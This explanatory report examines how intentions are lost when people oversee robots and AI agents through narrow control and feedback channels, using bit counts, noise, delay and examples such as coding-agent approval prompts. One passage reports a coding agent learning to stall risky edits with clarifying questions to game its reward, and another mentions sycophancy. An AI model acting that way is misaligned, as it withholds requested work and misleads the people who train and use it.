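# What Is Lost When People Oversee Agents Through Narrow Control and Feedback Interfaces

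## The signals people use to direct and judge an agent

People who use robots and AI agents need ways to direct them and to tell them how well they did. For example, a surgeon moves instruments inside a patient with hand controllers, and a programmer reads a command that a coding agent proposes to run and clicks to allow it. An agent is a robot or software system that chooses at least some of its own actions, and its overseer is the person who directs, judges or corrects it. An interface is the set of devices, displays and questions through which the two exchange signals. A channel is a single route through the interface, such as the motion of a joystick or a stop button.

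An overseer's intention is everything they want of the agent's behaviour, including its goal, manner, limits, priorities, exceptions and reasons. Most channels convey much less than that, sometimes only a tilt of a stick or the word "yes". Engineers have dealt with this mismatch since they first built remote-controlled arms in the 1940s, and machine learning researchers met it again when they began to train systems on human judgements. Both groups have to ask which parts of an intention reach the agent and which parts it has to guess.

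### Control and feedback

A control signal changes what the agent does now, while a feedback signal changes what it learns and therefore what it does later. A driver controls an ordinary car by turning the steering wheel, but the car doesn't learn from this. Someone who scores recordings of a robot's deliveries from last week is giving feedback, which doesn't direct the robot's current movements.

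A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses an action in each situation. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$*, write it as $\pi(a_t \mid o_t)$, the probability of action $a_t$ given the observation $o_t$ at time $t$. A trajectory is one stretch of behaviour, written as a sequence $(o_0, a_0, o_1, a_1, \dots, o_T)$. For a robot arm, this is what the cameras showed, what the arm did, what the cameras showed next, and so on. A reward function $r(o_t, a_t)$ gives each step a number, and a trajectory's score is the sum of these numbers. Learning here means reinforcement learning, which adjusts the policy so that its trajectories score higher on average.

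The reward function stands in for what the overseer wants, and designers seldom have it to begin with. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, set out the problem for a robot arm that carries a mug of coffee past a seated person:

$$R_\theta = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \theta_i \phi_i - \lambda \lVert u_h \rVert^2$$

Each $\phi_i$ measures one of $N$ features of the task, such as how upright the mug is or how high it travels above the table, and $\theta_i$ is the weight of that feature. The last term subtracts a penalty for the person's effort, since the person would rather not push. In that term, $u_h$ is the force the person applies at the arm's joints, and $\lambda$ sets how much the effort counts. Only the person knows the full list of weights, $\theta$, so the robot has to estimate it from the pushes.

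The same push can be control alone, or both control and feedback, depending on how the robot uses it. Conventional controllers treat a push as a disturbance, so the arm gives way but returns to its planned path when the person lets go, and the person has to push again. In the method of Losey and colleagues, the robot also uses the push to revise its estimate of $\theta$, which changes the rest of the motion. Remote takeovers can also provide both control and feedback. Amin and colleagues trained a robot model to fold laundry and make espresso partly on episodes in which the robot went wrong and an expert took the controls to correct it.

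Software offers a clearer example because the conversion from act to number is explicit. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, trains the model that suggests a programmer's next edit on whether people accept its suggestions. Pressing the Tab key is both control, because it inserts the code, and positive feedback for the model. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain's *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* works through a simplified version in which an accepted suggestion earns a reward of 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing no suggestion earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, showing the suggestion earns on average $0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$, so a policy that maximises reward shows a suggestion only when it estimates that chance to be above one in four. When a programmer accepts, the training process receives the 0.75 but no information about why the programmer wanted the code.

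A numerical reward can drift from what people want. Cursor's coding agent, Composer, earned part of its reward from the edits it made and could not be penalised for code it had not written. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Users often want such questions, but the reward never came to favour editing again, so the engineers had to change it.

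### From the joystick to the approval prompt

In teleoperation, a person controls a machine from a distance and watches the result. Niemeyer, Preusche and colleagues, in *Telerobotics*, trace it to Raymond Goertz, who built systems in the 1940s and 1950s that let people handle radioactive material from behind shielded walls. The first systems had an on–off switch array for the motors and gave the operator no sense of touch. They were slow and awkward, and Goertz turned to pairs of mechanically linked arms, which let operators use natural hand motions and passed forces and vibrations back to them.

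In supervisory control, a person gives an occasional goal or instruction and the machine carries it out by itself. The idea took hold in the 1960s as a way to deal with signal delays. Signals take minutes to reach Mars, so the operators of NASA's rovers specify where a movement should end, and the rover uses its own sensors to get there. Similarly, when one of Waymo's driverless taxis encounters an unclear situation, its software sends a question to a remote employee and may use or reject the reply. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 such employees were on duty at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles.

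Shared autonomy lies between the two. The machine infers what the person wants and supplies part of the action. *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues, 2025) describes a common form in which the command that moves the robot is a weighted average of the person's input and the machine's. The machine's share can grow as its estimate of the goal becomes more certain. Surgical researchers have proposed a version in which the robot adds the motion of a beating heart to the surgeon's commands, so that the surgeon can work as though the heart were still.

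Teleoperation, supervisory control and shared autonomy are ways to direct an agent. Three other kinds of signal serve mainly to teach it. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Mehta and Losey, 2022) explains them using the example of a robot arm on a factory floor. A worker gives a demonstration by guiding the arm through the whole task, a correction by pushing, pulling or twisting it to fix part of its motion, and a preference, or comparison, by watching several attempts and ranking them.

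Each kind of signal has its own limits. A comparison is relative. As Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the answer a rater chooses is often not correct in any absolute sense, only better than the alternatives, and every answer on offer may be wrong. A correction can take many forms, including a shove, a stop button or a rejected edit. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, define one as a change $\Delta\xi$ to a trajectory $\xi$ such that the person prefers $\xi + \Delta\xi$ to $\xi$, which leaves open whether the new trajectory is good or only less bad. For demonstrations, they make the stronger assumption that the person shows the best possible behaviour. That is hard to do through an interface, and many robot demonstrations now come from teleoperation. The Maniformer team's *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot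 Data Quality* (2026) draws on more than 200,000 hours of such demonstrations.

An approval prompt describes an action the agent proposes, and the overseer allows or denies it. A denial blocks the action, and it also becomes feedback if the developer trains on it. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the company's coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask by default before running commands or changing files. In August 2026, Anthropic made an automated check the default on its individual and team plans. The check allows safe actions and blocks risky ones, so most approval requests no longer reach the user.

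### The coffee and the laptop

A person might use a joystick to steer a robot arm carrying a cup of coffee across a table with an open laptop in the middle. The person wants the coffee beside a colleague's notebook. The cup must never pass above the laptop, and it should move slowly when full. If someone reaches in, the arm should stop.

The goal is the cup's final position. Moving slowly with a full cup is the manner, and keeping away from the space above the laptop is a limit, which holds even if the detour takes longer. The rule about someone reaching in is an exception that suspends the delivery. It also implies a priority, since protecting a person's hand matters more than delivering the coffee on time. The reasons for these instructions are that coffee can ruin laptops and scald people.

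These parts are worth keeping separate because the arm's behavior reveals each of them differently. Anyone who sees where the cup ended up can infer the goal, but not the manner in which the arm was supposed to move it. A limit shows only as a region the arm did not enter, and on any given trip the arm stays out of many regions, mostly for no reason. An exception doesn't show until its condition occurs, so a hundred deliveries across an empty table contain no evidence that the arm should stop for a hand.

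A person's reasons are the hardest thing to recover from motion, and they determine what the robot should do in cases nobody planned for. If the person is worried about spills, the robot may carry the cup over the laptop when the cup has a lid. If the person is on a video call and does not want an arm in front of the camera, the robot should avoid the laptop even when the cup has a lid. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, tested a version of this with teaching examples they generated themselves. The robot was supposed to avoid a laptop when carrying an open cup but could ignore it when the cup was closed. An earlier learning method, whose inputs gave the positions of objects but not their attributes, learned the same avoidance for both cups. More teaching could not have helped, because the method could not represent whether the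 cup was closed.

### Five ways to lose part of an intention

Part of a person's intention can fail to reach the agent in at least five ways. These categories overlap, and they are this report's own rather than a standard classification in robotics or machine learning.

The person may send too little information because the channel's bandwidth, the amount of information it can carry, is limited. With the joystick, the person can move this cup slowly on this trip but can't explain that they are doing so because it is full.

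A signal can also express a clear intention correctly but arrive too late. Suppose the person watches the table on a screen that lags by half a second. When a colleague's hand appears, the person lets go of the stick, but the cup has already reached the hand.

People send some signals without paying attention. Suppose the arm asks for approval before each movement, and after forty harmless requests the person clicks "approve" out of habit on one that takes the cup straight over the laptop. Something similar probably happens with coding agents. Users approved 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) attributes that rate partly to reflex.

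Even a timely and careful signal may fit more than one intention. Suppose a person grabs a robot arm and drags it away from a laptop. Ngui and colleagues observe that this also moves the arm away from the table edge, lengthens its path and changes its posture, so someone who cared only about the edge might have made the same movement. Formal models therefore treat feedback as a choice among the signals the person could have given, and infer which intentions would have led to that choice.

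Finally, the interface may add something the person did not mean. If the video lags, the person may overshoot the notebook and bring the cup back, which leaves a hook at the end of the recorded demonstration. A learner that cannot tell the hook from the rest will treat it as part of how the person wants the cup moved. In robot trials by the Maniformer team, policies trained on demonstrations with detours kept about 90% of the extra path length. Losey and colleagues found a related problem when people pushed a robot's arm. An arm with many joints is hard to move in just one respect, so a robot that learned from every aspect of a push learned things the person had not intended.

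One case shows how hard it can be to tell these losses apart. In January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus and sent its remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An employee in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. There was no crash, according to the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the office of Senator Edward J. Markey, raises the question of whether delay had left the employee with outdated information. Waymo puts the typical one-way delay to its US centres at about 150 milliseconds, so delay is an unlikely cause, though it could have been longer than usual in this case. The employee would also have answered "No" after misreading the screen in a hurry, or if they had a different idea of what counts as an active signal.

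## Bandwidth: how much an interface can carry

Engineers measure the bandwidth of a joystick or a yes/no button in bits, a unit from information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in the 1940s to study telecommunications.

### Bits, mutual information and capacity

A bit is the amount of information that halves a set of equally likely possibilities. If the robot arm assigns equal probability to a lid on the cup mattering or not mattering, a truthful "yes" or "no" from the person conveys one bit. Two answers to unrelated questions leave a quarter of the possibilities, and $n$ such answers identify one of $2^n$ possibilities.

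Often the possibilities are not equally likely, and then a signal that the receiver could have predicted conveys less. Entropy measures the uncertainty in a quantity $X$ whose values $x$ have probabilities $p(x)$:

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)$$

Anthropic reported that users approved 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. At that rate, an approval conveys about 0.04 bit and a denial about 5 bits. Because denials are rare, the average is at most 0.19 bit per prompt.

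Mutual information is the uncertainty that a signal removes. If $X$ is what the overseer wants and $Y$ is the signal that arrives, it is

$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y)$$

where $H(X \mid Y)$ is the uncertainty that remains once the agent has the signal. The capacity of a channel is the largest mutual information that any way of using it can achieve. It is only a ceiling. A person can use a channel of high capacity carelessly, or send signals that the agent can't interpret, and convey almost nothing.

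### Bit counts for common signals

If a signal has $k$ possible values and no errors, it carries at most $\log_2 k$ bits.

| Signal | Possible values | Most it can carry |
|---|---|---|
| Approve or deny | 2 | 1 bit |
| Comparison of two behaviours | 2 | 1 bit |
| Rating on five levels | 5 | 2.3 bits |
| Ranking of four behaviours | 4! = 24 | 4.6 bits |
| Ranking of ten behaviours | 10! = 3,628,800 | 21.8 bits |

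A ranking of four behaviours settles six pairwise comparisons but carries less than six bits, because some comparisons follow from others. If someone prefers the first behaviour to the second and the second to the third, the ranking must also place the first above the third.

A finer rating scale can carry more information, up to 6.6 bits per rating with a hundred levels, but people can't use so many levels consistently. *Glass+Skin* (2019), an experiment on touch-screen commands, describes how the information users actually transmit levels off as the number of options grows, while the time they need to choose keeps rising. Bits per second therefore peak at some intermediate number of options.

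Pointing needs a different count, because a hand can stop anywhere. Fitts' law, which the psychologist Paul Fitts proposed in 1954, predicts the time a person takes to reach a target of width $W$ at distance $D$. In the version that is now common, the difficulty of the movement is

$$ID = \log_2\left(\frac{D}{W} + 1\right)$$

and the time is $a + b \cdot ID$, where $a$ and $b$ depend on the person and the device. Suppose the person points to a spot 2 cm wide beside the notebook, 30 cm from where the pointer starts. The difficulty is $\log_2(30/2 + 1) = 4$ bits, as if the person had picked one of sixteen places in a row. Fitts' original formula, with $2D/W$ inside the logarithm, gives 4.9 bits for the same movement. The difference is a reminder that these bits are partly a convention. *A Feedback Information-Theoretic Transmission Scheme (FITTS) for Modeling Trajectory Variability* (2018)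 calls Fitts' first statement of the law a "vague analogy" with Shannon's formula for capacity and notes that researchers have often questioned its theoretical basis.

The law is still a good way to compare devices. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* reports about 4.8 to 6.4 bits per second for people using a mouse and 0.3 to 0.5 for people using Brainfingers, a brain–computer interface (a device that turns signals from the brain into commands). The 4-bit movement to the notebook takes 0.8 seconds at 5 bits per second and 10 seconds at 0.4.

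*The Value of Interaction in Data Intelligence* (2018) puts the state of a mouse, meaning the pointer's position and two buttons, at about 23 bits. A computer that reads this state a hundred times a second can receive about 2,300 bits per second, several hundred times what the person conveys by pointing. Most of the recorded detail doesn't affect where the pointer ends up, and the person didn't choose it.

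### What noise costs

People make mistakes when they judge behaviour, and mistakes cost more information than one might expect. Researchers who test brain–computer interfaces use a formula for the bits in one selection from $N$ options at accuracy $P$, which *Real-world evaluation of deep learning decoders for motor imagery EEG-based BCIs* includes in its measure of communication speed:

$$\log_2 N + P\log_2 P + (1-P)\log_2\frac{1-P}{N-1}$$

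A comparison has $N = 2$. A judge who is right 75% of the time conveys $1 - 0.311 - 0.5 \approx 0.19$ bit, less than a fifth of what a perfect judge conveys. At 90% accuracy the figure is 0.53 bit, and at 50% it is zero, because the answers are no better than coin tosses. A judge who is always wrong conveys a full bit if the listener knows this, because the listener can reverse every answer.

An intention can easily need more bits than that. Suppose the instructions for the coffee consist of ten independent yes/no conditions, such as whether the arm may pass above the notebook and whether a lid lifts the ban on crossing the laptop. This gives $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible intentions. If all are equally likely, an overseer needs ten perfect answers to identify the right one. With answers that are right 75% of the time, the minimum is $10/0.1887$, or about 53 answers.

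Even 53 is an optimistic figure, because getting close to it requires cleverly designed questions whose answers can be checked against one another. The simple method is to repeat each question and take the majority answer. Asking each question 19 times lowers the chance of a wrong majority to just under 1%. Ten conditions then require 190 answers, and there is still about a 9% chance of getting at least one condition wrong.

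These counts are all totals. Controlling a changing system also requires a minimum number of bits per second, but a person can communicate a fixed intention slowly.

### Ten bits per second

The person at one end of the interface has a limit too. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate that human behaviour conveys about 10 bits per second. For a given task, they count only the differences between actions that affect the result. When a typist copies a manuscript, for example, which keys they press counts, but how hard they press them does not. A fast typist working at 120 words a minute presses about ten keys a second. Each key conveys only about one bit, because English is so predictable that a reader can often guess the next letter, so the total is about 10 bits per second. Meister explains in The Transmitter's *Explaining ‘the largest unexplained number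 in brain science’* that this is equivalent to the typist being able to produce any of about 1,000 strings of letters in the next second.

Estimates for other activities are similar, though they range from about 5 to 45 bits per second. Pressing the right key when a light comes on yields about 5, and the arm movements Fitts studied yield 10 to 12. A champion memorising a shuffled deck of cards reaches 18. Reading yields 28 to 45, and speech yields 39 in one comparison of 17 languages. Zheng and Meister say that the speech figure does not account for much of the redundancy in language, and they get about 13 bits per second for narration at a comfortable pace. They are mainly interested in the gap between behaviour and the roughly one billion bits per second that enter through the eyes. A factor of four hardly matters next to that gap, but it matters more to someone designing an interface.

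Perception seems to run at about the same rate as action, which suggests that the typist's fingers don't set the limit. Zheng and Meister's evidence comes from Rubik's cube contests in which a competitor studies the cube and then solves it blindfolded. A cube has about $2^{65}$ arrangements, and one champion took in the arrangement in 5.5 seconds, or 11.8 bits per second, with almost no movement.

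Another objection is that the estimate leaves out unconscious signals. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that including the signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip would make the rate "vastly higher", but found the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks. *Let Us Dance Just a Little Bit More* (2011) had already criticised Fitts' method for ignoring free movement, such as dance, and the movement of several body parts at once. *Surface Electromyography as a Natural Human-Machine Interface* (2021) cites estimates that differ by body part: 10 bits per second for the arm, 23 for the wrist and 38 for the fingers.

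Part of the dispute is about whether thought is faster than the behaviour that expresses it. Anthony Zador, another neuroscientist, told *Scientific American* that conscious thought seems to have a built-in speed limit. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, is more cautious, because the measurements all come from people using their ordinary bodies to do fixed tasks, and so don't show whether plans form faster in the brain than people can express them.

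The estimate therefore seems reliable for deliberate choices, such as answering a question about a robot's behaviour, but less reliable for skilled movement. Someone carrying a full cup by hand makes many small adjustments without deciding on any of them, and some of these may show how they want the cup moved.

Even 10 bits per second is far more than most feedback interfaces accept. A rater who takes thirty seconds to compare two recordings conveys at most one bit, because the question allows only two answers. The rater could have conveyed about 300 bits in that time by typing or speaking.

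### Whether more labels can help

Each answer carries little information, and Cao (2025) argues in *The Alignment Bottleneck* that collecting more answers through a fixed channel can't reduce error below a certain level.

The argument begins with a chain, $U \to H \to Y$. Here $U$ is what people want, $H$ is the judgement they form, and $Y$ is the signal they give. A person might want the laptop kept dry, judge from a video that the cup passed too close to it, and press "worse". Each step can lose information, and a later step cannot restore what an earlier one lost. The signal therefore carries at most $C$ bits about what people want, where $C$ is the smaller of the capacities of the two steps. (Cao also conditions on the context $S$, which the learner can see, and averages over contexts.)

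Next, Cao assumes $M$ equally likely intentions that differ enough for the best behaviour under one to be clearly wrong under every other. In the simplest case a behaviour is either right or wrong. Fano's inequality, a standard result about guessing from incomplete information, then gives

$$P(\text{error}) \ge 1 - \frac{C + 1}{\log_2 M}$$

With 1,024 intentions, $\log_2 M = 10$. If the agent receives 1 bit, its error is at least $1 - 2/10 = 0.8$, and if it receives 8 bits, its error is at least $1 - 9/10 = 0.1$. At 9 bits or more, the bound no longer limits the error.

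These floors are lower than the errors an agent would usually make. One perfect yes/no answer leaves 512 possible intentions, so a guess is wrong 99.8% of the time. Eight perfect answers leave four, and a guess is wrong 75% of the time. The floors are lower because Fano's inequality also covers channels that deliver information unevenly. A signal that reveals the whole intention four times in five, and nothing otherwise, also carries 8 bits on average, but a guess is then wrong only about 20% of the time.

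The bound depends heavily on the assumption that intentions clearly differ. Cao's general formula includes a multiplier for how bad it is to act on the wrong intention. When the task is to rank ten items and the loss is the share of pairs in the wrong order, two rankings may differ in only one of 45 pairs. The multiplier is then 1/45, so the lower bound on error can never exceed about 2%. A mistake about whether to stop for a hand is much worse, so the bound is stronger for a few serious conditions than for many fine gradations.

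Cao's claim about labels relies on the bound not containing $m$, the number of labels. Whether this supports the claim depends on what $Y$ means. In Cao's definitions, the agent chooses its behaviour based on a single signal $Y$ and its context. The $m$ labels train the rule that converts a signal into behaviour. When Cao adds up the information in the whole dataset, each label is paired with a newly drawn intention, and the total grows in proportion to $m$.

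The theorem concerns one signal about a new intention. A single one-bit reply from an assistant's next user conveys at most one bit about what that user wants, however many people the assistant has already learned from. This limit matters for agents that must act on one click.

Further labels about the same intention can still be useful. To account for them, $Y$ has to stand for the whole record of answers, and $C$ for the information that record can carry. Ten perfect answers to ten different questions identify one of 1,024 intentions, although each answer carries only one bit. With the judge who is right 75% of the time, nineteen independent answers to one question cut the error from 25% to under 1%. If "feedback" means everything the overseer has sent, both examples contradict Cao's claim about what more labels cannot do.

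Repetition doesn't help when the person makes the same mistake each time. Suppose the person watches through a camera that hides depth, so the cup seems to pass beside the laptop when it actually passes above it. The person will approve the movement every time. In Cao's chain, the information is lost between $U$ and $H$, so asking again only produces another report of the same judgement. A version of Cao's conclusion still holds here, as it does whenever the available questions can't distinguish two intentions, because no amount of data removes that limit.

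Cao also suggests that the bound may help explain sycophancy, the tendency of language models to tell users what they want to hear. Once a learner has extracted all the channel's information about what people want, further training would fit the channel's quirks, such as raters reliably favouring agreeable answers. But this bias can occur in a channel of any capacity, so it is weak evidence that capacity is the problem.

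### When sender and receiver differ in ability

A message can also fail because the receiver can't keep track of enough distinctions. Nixon (2026), in *Semantic Rate-Distortion for Bounded Multi-Agent Communication*, studies two agents that share an environment but have different amounts of memory. An agent with more memory can tell more histories apart. In one example, an agent with sixteen memory states distinguishes 781 classes of history, while an agent with one state distinguishes 289.

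Nixon derives a critical rate, which is the logarithm of the sender's number of classes minus the logarithm of the receiver's. In the example it is $\log_2 781 - \log_2 289 \approx 1.4$ bits per step. If all classes are about equally common, no code below this rate lets the receiver act fully as the sender intends. Regular behaviour makes some classes much more common than others, which can lower the necessary rate. Nixon's tests used eight simulated environments, and in one test the rate fell by a factor of up to 19.

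Nixon lists human oversight of AI among the applications, as a floor on learning from human feedback. In that application, the AI is the sender and the person is the receiver, which fits an agent that has to explain a situation to its overseer. An approval or a comparison goes the other way, from the person, who distinguishes less, to the agent, which distinguishes more. The same subtraction then gives a negative number, so the theory sets no barrier. The effect on feedback is indirect, because an overseer who can't follow what the agent is doing will judge it badly.

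Communication from agent to person also has more room to improve than communication from person to agent. According to *Leverage Laws* (2026), a framework for people who work with AI agents, a person can convey at most about 20 bits per second to an agent by speaking. An agent can show a person much more with a good diagram or dashboard. But improving one direction doesn't help when the other is the bottleneck, so a better dashboard won't speed up an exchange limited by the person's replies.

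### What the bits are about

A bit rate does not show what the information is about. *SONIC* reports a test in which researchers played rapid sequences of tones to sheep and recorded from the auditory cortex with a Paradromics implant. A neural network identified the tones from the recordings at more than 200 bits per second, which is higher than the rate at which human speech conveys linguistic information. Those bits identified tones the researchers had chosen and carried no information about what the sheep wanted.

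Jiang raises the same problem for people. An implant may pick up a word someone considered and rejected, or a movement they prepared and cancelled. A decoder can use such signals to predict behaviour, but they become communication only when the person selects and confirms them. Jiang also explains why a few bits can be enough. Two people in conversation share a language, a history and a view of the room, so a few words can refer to a great deal that both already know. A learner that already knows a lot can benefit in the same way.

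A mouse that reports its state a hundred times a second sends about 138,000 bits during a minute of steering a robot arm that is carrying coffee, and all of them may describe the position of the person's hand. Suppose the person is instead asked whether the laptop is off limits only because of spills, and answers "yes". That answer is one bit, but if the arm's software includes a model of what a lid does, the arm can infer that it may carry a closed cup over the laptop.

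## Delay: signals that arrive too late

A signal loses its value faster when the situation changes faster. A person can take a minute to answer a question about why the laptop is off limits, because the answer will still be true. But if a hand reaches across the table, letting go of the joystick helps only if it happens within a fraction of a second.

### The control loop

Someone who steers a robot arm by camera works in a loop. They move the stick, the arm moves, the picture shows the result, and they adjust. Latency is the time between the person's signal and the moment they see its effect. The Maniformer team's *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* breaks it down as follows:

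$$L = c + p + m + v$$

Here $L$ is the total latency, $c$ is the time the command takes to reach the robot, $p$ is the time taken to process it, and $v$ is the time the video takes to come back. The robot's parts respond in parallel, so $m$ is the response time of the slowest part that the task needs. If the command takes 40 milliseconds, processing 20, the arm 80, the gripper 150 and the video 60, the total is 270 milliseconds. A faster arm would not reduce this total, because the gripper is slower.

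Processing delay is easy to underestimate. The team found that some filters for smoothing out a shaky hand's movements take less than 0.01 milliseconds to compute but make the robot's motion lag by more than 200 milliseconds. The lag comes from the smoothing itself, because each smoothed position depends partly on where the hand was a moment earlier, so a faster computer doesn't remove it.

At a latency of 270 milliseconds, a cup moving at 20 cm per second travels about 5 cm after the person decides to stop it. If the person is reacting to something unexpected, such as a hand, a reaction time of 200 milliseconds adds another 4 cm.

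### Move and wait

Delays of several seconds are unavoidable when people control a robot in space, and engineers once suspected that such delays would make remote manipulation impossible. Sheridan and Ferrell (1963), in *Remote Manipulative Control with Transmission Delay*, tested this by asking people to grasp a small block with a simple manipulator under delays of up to 3.2 seconds. People could still do it by moving without feedback, stopping to wait for the result, and then making a correction. Ferrell (1965), in *Remote manipulation with transmission delay*, named this strategy "move-and-wait" and reported that most operators adopted it spontaneously.

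Because people were so consistent, the time they needed was predictable from their performance without a delay. The prediction can be written as

$$t(I) = t_0(I) + N(I)\,(t_r + t_d)$$

where $I$ is the difficulty of the task, which rises with the distance to the target and falls with the margin for error, as in Fitts' law. The first term, $t_0(I)$, is the time the task takes without a delay. $N(I)$ is the number of corrective movements, each of which costs one wait. A wait lasts for the delay, $t_d$, plus the person's reaction time, $t_r$, which Sheridan and Ferrell set at 0.2 seconds.

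Suppose it takes 8 seconds to deliver the coffee without a delay, and the movement needs five corrections. With a delay of 3 seconds, the predicted time is $8 + 5 \times 3.2 = 24$ seconds. Halving the delay reduces this to 16.5 seconds. Keeping the 3-second delay but widening the space beside the notebook, so that the person needs only two corrections, reduces it to 14.4 seconds.

The first experiments used a manipulator that could move in very few ways. Black (1970), in *Factorial Study of Remote Manipulation with Transmission Time Delay*, repeated the test with an arm that could move and turn in every direction. Black threaded one video tape through two recorders so that the picture reached the operator 3.5 seconds late. Three students stacked blocks, moved pegs between holes and fitted plates over pegs. All three used move-and-wait without being told about it.

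The tasks took about ten times as long as without the delay. Completion time rose linearly with the number of waits, and each wait added slightly more than 3.5 seconds, as the formula predicts. By that formula, a task that the delay lengthens from 5 seconds to 50 contains about twelve waits.

Black also found that the delay mattered most where the task required precision. With the delay, the final positioning of an object took up a larger share of the total time. When the students fitted a plate over a peg, a tighter hole made a clear difference to their positioning time with the delay but little difference without it.

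The students also couldn't hold their hands still during the 3.5-second wait. Even breathing could move the control enough to spoil a precise alignment, so Black recommended a brake to hold the arm in place between moves. This drift is an artefact of the interface, since nobody wanted the arm to move that way.

Move-and-wait therefore preserves what a movement achieves better than how it is carried out. The robot sets the coffee beside the notebook, but it starts and stops along the way, which nobody would choose to do with a full cup. A robot trained on the recording may copy those starts and stops.

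### What recent experiments measured

Modern systems have much shorter delays, but even a fifth of a second slows precise work considerably. In Maniformer's simulated test, operators moved a robot's hand to targets of different sizes, with ten trials per condition and a baseline latency of about 33 milliseconds. For a 2 cm target, they took about 13 seconds with no added delay, 26 seconds with 200 milliseconds added and 62 seconds with 800 milliseconds added. In both delayed conditions, the extra time was a little over 60 times the added delay, as if the task involved about sixty rounds of looking and adjusting, each lengthened by that delay.

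Surgery over a network raises the same problem. In *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Effects of Network Quality of Service* (Zhang, Roodabeh and Alemzadeh, 2026), 15 engineering students moved pegs across a board with simulated surgical instruments. One transfer took 22.1 seconds under normal conditions, 27.1 seconds with an average delay of 100 milliseconds, 34.1 seconds with 300 milliseconds and 47.9 seconds with 500 milliseconds. Three movements that ended in contact, such as reaching for the peg, accounted for about 21 of the 26 seconds added by the 500-millisecond delay.

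The students also made more mistakes. Under normal conditions, they completed 266 of 267 transfers, with five collisions. With a 500-millisecond delay, they completed 83 of 90, with 26 collisions. The experiment delayed only the commands, not the video. That makes little difference for a pegboard that doesn't move, but a surgeon whose video also lagged would be slower to notice bleeding.

The effect is more severe when the object keeps moving. *ExtremControl* (2026) describes a system in which a person's body movements control a humanoid robot with a latency of only about 50 milliseconds. The researchers added delays and ran ten trials of each task at each latency:

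| Latency | Ping-pong balls returned | Time a ball stayed on the paddle | Time to stack cubes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 ms | 80% | 7.3 s | 7.6 s |
| 100 ms | 60% | 3.6 s | 8.3 s |
| 150 ms | 30% | 1.3 s | 9.5 s |
| 200 ms | 20% | 1.5 s | 10.1 s |

The exact slowdown is uncertain because there were only ten trials and stacking times varied by several seconds between them. The contrast between tasks is clearer, since with a 200-millisecond delay the operator stacked the cubes about a third more slowly but missed most of the balls.

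These results also qualify the Maniformer team's finding that reducing latency below about 100 milliseconds brings little further benefit. That finding came from reaching for stationary targets. When the operator had to balance a ball, raising latency from 50 to 100 milliseconds halved the time they could keep it balanced.

Even when objects stay still, people need enough time to wait for a delayed response. Rakita, Mutlu and Gleicher (2020), in *Effects of Onset Latency and Robot Speed Delays on Mimicry-Control Teleoperation*, asked 21 people to control a robot arm by moving their own arm. One task was to put two foam blocks in a bin within a minute. At latencies of 500 and 750 milliseconds, nobody finished in time. In *Determining the Threshold of Time-Delay for Teleoperation Accuracy and Efficiency*, people tracing a path began to alternate between moving and pausing when the delay exceeded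 about 1.5 seconds, which kept them accurate but took longer. When the experimenters set the pace, people were less accurate, and some could not finish in the 90 seconds allowed.

Rakita and colleagues also tested whether a slow robot causes the same trouble as one that responds late. They reduced the arm's top speed until it fell behind the person by similar amounts, but it still started moving almost at once. People adapted easily, often by exaggerating their own movements, and their tracing tended to become more accurate. They could see straight away whether a slow arm was going in the right direction. When an arm responds late, people have to guess whether a correction is already on its way, and if they react to the outdated view by correcting again, they overshoot.

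### How many bits a growing error needs

While the operator waits, a cube stays where it is, but a ball that has started to roll off a paddle keeps rolling. The error in the ball's position grows by itself, so the operator has to send information faster than the error grows.

The data-rate theorem, which control theorists proved around 2000, states how much faster. In its simplest form it applies to a linear system that moves in steps:

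$$x_{t+1} = A x_t + B u_t$$

Here $x_t$ is the error at step $t$, which may have several components, and $u_t$ is the correction. The matrix $A$ describes how the error changes by itself, and $B$ describes how corrections affect it. The growth factors are the sizes of $A$'s eigenvalues, $\lambda_i$. They are the amounts by which the independent parts of the error multiply at each step. To bring the error under control through a channel that carries $R$ bits per step without mistakes, it is necessary that

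$$R > \sum_{|\lambda_i| \ge 1} \log_2 |\lambda_i|$$

Parts of the error that shrink by themselves have growth factors below 1 and do not count.

An error that doubles at each step has a growth factor of 2, and $\log_2 2 = 1$, so the controller needs more than one bit per step. Suppose the error could be anywhere in a range 1 mm wide. One step later, the range is 2 mm wide. A correction can shift the range but can't narrow it, because the error's position within it is unknown. A one-bit message can identify which half contains the error, which brings the range back to 1 mm. One bit per step therefore only keeps the uncertainty constant, and reducing it takes more than one bit.

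If the one-bit message comes only every ten steps, the range grows to $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ mm before the message halves it to 512 mm. After another ten steps and another message, the range is about 262 metres. No correction strategy can prevent this growth. One bit every ten steps is enough only if the error grows by less than about 7% per step, a growth factor below $2^{1/10} \approx 1.07$.

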